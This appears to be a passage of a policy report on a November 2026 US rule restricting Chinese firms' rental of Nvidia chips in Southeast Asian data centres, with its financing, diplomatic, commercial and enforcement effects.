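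Chinese-linked data-centre owners are the most exposed to the rule. The two largest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. Their main tenants now face the licence requirement, and they cannot use the exception for US companies. American private equity firms own four of the ten and were considering selling all four, but may now find it harder to get a good price.

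Data centres in Southeast Asia have received $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) since 2023. The amounts below were calculated by applying Garcia Herrero's percentages to that total.

| Lenders | Share of loans | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
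| Others and unidentified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

Only a small part of this is known to depend on China. Chinese and Southeast Asian banks have lent $3.6 billion to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese companies, though Garcia Herrero warns that data are scarce. Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in the region. ByteDance has a large income from other businesses, so lending to it is probably safer than lending to a small provider whose only customer is ByteDance.

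Some financing for Malaysian data centres stalled before the rule existed, as banks reacted to the Megaspeed scandal and the prospect of new limits. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in the country had stalled. After the rule, banks suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (Radar Digital, 2026), a second-hand account of a Financial Times report.

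Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, said investors had become more selective but had not left (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said operators often reserve more electricity than they need, to lock in the price. Some of that capacity might therefore never have opened anyway.

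### Responses from governments and Nvidia

**China** threatened to retaliate but did not say how. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks before the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. China's control of rare earths and other critical minerals gives it considerable leverage in those talks.

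**Malaysia** told companies to comply with the rule but tried to limit its own concessions. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should follow the US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to explain how the licences would work and what providers could offer third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, his ministry ordered that data centres be told not to host or serve them.

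On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept the same condition for companies from China or other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about chips that companies make in Malaysia, so his statement was not necessarily a rejection of the November rule. He did not say whether Malaysian data centres could rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

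Singapore offered to help US officials inspect companies on its territory. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected the effect on trade to be manageable because only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are used in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He was more concerned about the companies that use those chips. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" to US technology for users in Singapore.

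As far as is known, Nvidia had not publicly supported or opposed the rule by early December. The day after BIS announced it, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, and said its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls (The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026)). The forecast suggests that Nvidia expected the rule to do little immediate damage.

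Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on the pause in server shipments, which gives some support to Yicai Global's account. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), Nvidia and its partners were still deciding what the rule required of them, so the pause may be temporary.

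### Changes that began before the rule

Three weeks of evidence is not enough to separate the rule's effects from those of other events at the time. The Megaspeed scandal broke on 8 November, Nvidia was already limiting its partners' Chinese business, and US developers were acting against distillation.

| Change | First reported or visible | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Falling B300 rents outside China | October 2026 | Unclear; the fall began before the rule |
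| Moonshot's search for chips in Europe | 6 November | Foreign demand for its models; fear of tighter limits |
| Providers reducing their Chinese business | Early November | Nvidia's 51% revenue requirement |
| Stalled loans in Malaysia | 13 November | Megaspeed scandal |
| Delay to GLM-5.5 | November | Safeguards against distillation |
| End of Moonshot's Indonesian deal | Week of 16 November | None reported |
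| Pause in Nvidia's server shipments | Late November | Pressure on Nvidia over Megaspeed |

Existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so most rentals that were running in November could legally continue into the new year. What happens to those rentals will be better evidence of the rule's effects than the first cancellations are.

### Whether renting is as good as owning

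The main argument for restricting rentals is that a control on sales fails if the buyer can rent the same chip. BIS and John Moolenaar of the House committee on China both make this argument. Training a model takes as many operations on a rented chip as on an owned one, and the developer ends up with the same parameters.

Over several years, though, a company gets more from owning a chip than from renting one. An owner can keep using the chip for new models, or for military work that a foreign provider would refuse. A renter depends on the provider's timetable and has to stop when the contract ends.

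Opponents of restriction are right that renting chips does not build the same lasting capacity as owning them, but this argument is weaker for any single model. DeepSeek needed its cluster for only about two months to complete V3's final training run. Had it rented the chips, it would have kept the model after returning them. Supporters of restriction are therefore right that renting can produce the same model.

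### How much China would lose

Supporters also argue that rentals abroad are too large to ignore, and King makes a similar argument. By one estimate, these rentals make up nearly a quarter of China's computing power. Garcia Herrero says two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia.

Rented chips probably make up a larger share of the computing power used for training. If developers train their leading models almost entirely on Nvidia chips, the comparison should exclude Chinese-made chips. On ChinaTalk's central estimates, rented chips account for 53% of the remaining computing power, or 60% if the H20, a poor training chip, is also excluded. Moonshot's forecast also implies a share of at least half.

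The strongest reply is that developers may keep or replace this capacity by obtaining licences, using more Chinese chips or turning to smugglers. Some of the rented chips are used to serve customers outside China or run recommender systems, so removing those chips would do less to slow development of the next model.

Closing one channel would also have a limited effect on the national balance. If rentals were 32% of the Chinese total in 2027, ending them alone would raise Rhodium Group's projected US lead from 6 times to about 9, not the 12 it expects if smuggling and H200 sales are strictly limited as well:

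6 ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 8.8

### Control over chips outside China

Opponents of a ban can argue that letting Chinese developers rent chips is safer than letting them own chips, because a provider in Johor can disconnect a customer, whereas nobody can disconnect an H20 in a Chinese data centre. Nvidia came close to this position when it defended overseas clouds before the new rule.

Supporters of restriction can answer that Washington could not use this advantage until it regulated rentals. Before then, it did not know how much computing power Chinese companies rented, and an Indonesian telecom company had no duty to disconnect anyone. A provider that earns most of its revenue from one customer also has little reason to disconnect that customer voluntarily. Disconnecting a developer also does not recover a model it has already copied to China or published.

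Moonshot's cancelled deal supports parts of both arguments. It shows that US officials can quickly stop a rental, whereas they could not stop the use of chips already in China. But they needed the new rule to do it. They may be able to use this power on a large scale only once, because Chinese companies that expect to lose access will plan to do without it. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had already begun to shift their budgets for 2027.

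### Lost sales for Nvidia and its partners

Rentals to Chinese companies also earn money for American chipmakers and their foreign customers. Udinmwen quoted one reaction to Nvidia's earlier limit on its partners' Chinese revenue: "It will definitely hurt business." A full cut-off would cost such providers more than the limit.

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected overseas rentals to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That is about 790,000 B300s, which would cost roughly $54 billion at the ordinary server price. Nvidia's sales forecast for the current quarter is equivalent to $520 billion a year, so the lost growth would be worth roughly a tenth of its sales, or less after subtracting the server makers' share.

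Nvidia may lose much less than that while its chips are scarce, because it can sell a chip to a provider in Texas if it cannot sell it to one in Malaysia. This helps the Malaysian provider less, since it has already paid for a building and may still owe money on its servers. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia could no longer count on finding another buyer.

### Demand for Chinese-made chips

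Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that US controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He was talking about sales, but the argument applies to rentals too. A developer that can use Blackwell chips in Singapore has little reason to spend months adapting its software to Huawei's. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the new limits to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

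Supporters of restriction can reply that a shortage of manufacturing capacity, rather than weak demand, holds Chinese chipmakers back. Beijing was already steering state-funded data centres towards domestic chips before the rule. According to Garcia Herrero, AI chip designers must compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. She adds that the rule requires foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to obtain licences for chips designed in China, which closes off one alternative to SMIC.

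She also puts the performance of two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 55–75% below the H100's. ChinaTalk's figures are more favorable to Huawei, with the older Ascend 910C at 77% of the H100's 8-bit speed. The two comparisons probably measure different things.

The reply is convincing for 2027, when extra orders can do little to increase SMIC's chip output. It is less convincing over five or ten years, because reliable orders from Tencent and ByteDance would help chipmakers pay for new designs and factories, and would give programmers a reason to improve the software.

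### Costs for other countries

Malaysia and Singapore had no part in writing the rule but must adapt to it. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion. Garekar (2026) says in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule creates two tiers of companies in Singapore, because local providers need licences for shipments while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt.

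The new rule could work against another US aim, which is to keep foreign companies using American technology. A Singaporean company that has to wait for each shipment may decide that American technology is too unreliable to build its business on. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet offer an equal product, but they could try to win such customers later.

US officials would answer that they chose the five countries because of the risk of smuggling, and that honest companies can still obtain licences. American hyperscalers may also take over space that Chinese tenants leave, which would protect landlords and their lenders. Johari even saw clear rules as a benefit for investors. None of this is much help to a local cloud company that competes with Microsoft, because Microsoft is exempt and may become the new tenant.

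The two governments' main complaints also differ from Beijing's. Singapore wants access for its own companies, and Anwar wants to keep Chinese investment in chipmaking. Neither has argued that Chinese developers have a right to rent Blackwell chips.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

Before the rule, Avellar and Grunewald doubted that BIS had the money and technology to check chip exports properly. To enforce the new rule, BIS must also check for hidden customers and linked data centres, and find out what training runs are for. Singapore and Malaysia may help with inspections, but BIS cannot order them to.

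The worldwide control may be manageable because there are fairly few large clusters. If the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad were in clusters averaging 10,000, BIS would have about a hundred to examine. Some clusters are much larger, so the real number could be lower. The five-country requirement is likely to create more work, since even a hospital's single server can need a licence.

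Companies also do much of the enforcement themselves. Moonshot dropped its deal, Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments and banks withheld loans, all without BIS penalising anyone under the new rule. But this mostly affects companies with a reputation or a chip supply to protect. A shell company set up for one deal has much less to lose, and BIS would need its own investigators to find it.

If BIS decides applications slowly, banks and suppliers may also become too cautious, avoiding lawful projects because they cannot tell which ones will get a licence.

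### Customer checks, caps and monitored access

The November rule is a compromise because it allows small rentals and lets BIS approve large ones. Governments and researchers have proposed several other ways to control rentals without ending them.

Requiring providers to identify their customers, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would give officials more information about the market and would reduce Chinese access only modestly. But the proposal did not cover independent foreign providers, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through an intermediary unless the provider has to identify the final user.

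**Volume caps** limit how much computing power a customer can rent. The current cap applies to each data centre and its linked sites, and is suited to controlling training. A cap on each customer's total would also limit inference, but providers would have to report rentals to a central register, because no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

Monitored access would let a Chinese developer rent a large cluster if someone could inspect how the developer used the chips. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of computing power could be part of such a system. BIS could make access to the provider's logs a condition of a licence. Malaysia was considering a law to let its government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Malaysian government raised the idea on 12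 November, before BIS announced the rule.

An auditor could check the size of a rental from the provider's logs, but checking the rental's purpose would require access to the customer's code and data, which few developers would allow.

Singapore's talks on "trusted access" are meant to protect companies in Singapore from the new licensing requirements. Neither government has presented them as a way for Chinese developers to keep renting computing power there.

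### Disagreements about facts and aims

Several parts of the dispute are factual, and better evidence could narrow them within a year or two. Garcia Herrero suggests watching signs such as rents, Malaysian server imports, licence approvals and cancelled leases.

| Factual question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Will Chinese companies rent much less abroad? | Licence approvals; cancelled leases; rentals still running after February 2027 |
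| Will smuggling replace rentals? | Malaysian server imports compared with the servers working there; prices in Shenzhen |
| Can providers replace Chinese customers? | Rents for the same chips; new leases by US hyperscalers |
| Will Chinese models fall further behind? | Release dates and test results, with distillation taken into account |
| Will Chinese chipmakers benefit? | SMIC's output; how many leading models developers train on Chinese chips |

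Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures, because people want export controls to do different things. Those who mainly fear military use could accept a monitored rental for an ordinary chatbot, but those who want to keep Chinese AI as a whole behind American AI would object because the chatbot's developer gains skill and revenue from it. BIS's 2025 guidance was closer to the aim of preventing military use, while the November rule, which covers commercial models, is closer to the aim of keeping Chinese AI behind.

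A third aim is to keep the world, including China, dependent on American technology. BIS says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Huang gives this aim more weight, so he can regard a Chinese developer's use of Nvidia chips as a success, while Moolenaar sees it as a loophole.

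The dispute over Nvidia's new compliance committee is also about priorities. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state-run Global Times that the committee might make Nvidia safer but take away its competitive edge (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). A US official could accept that prediction and still think the added safety worth the loss.
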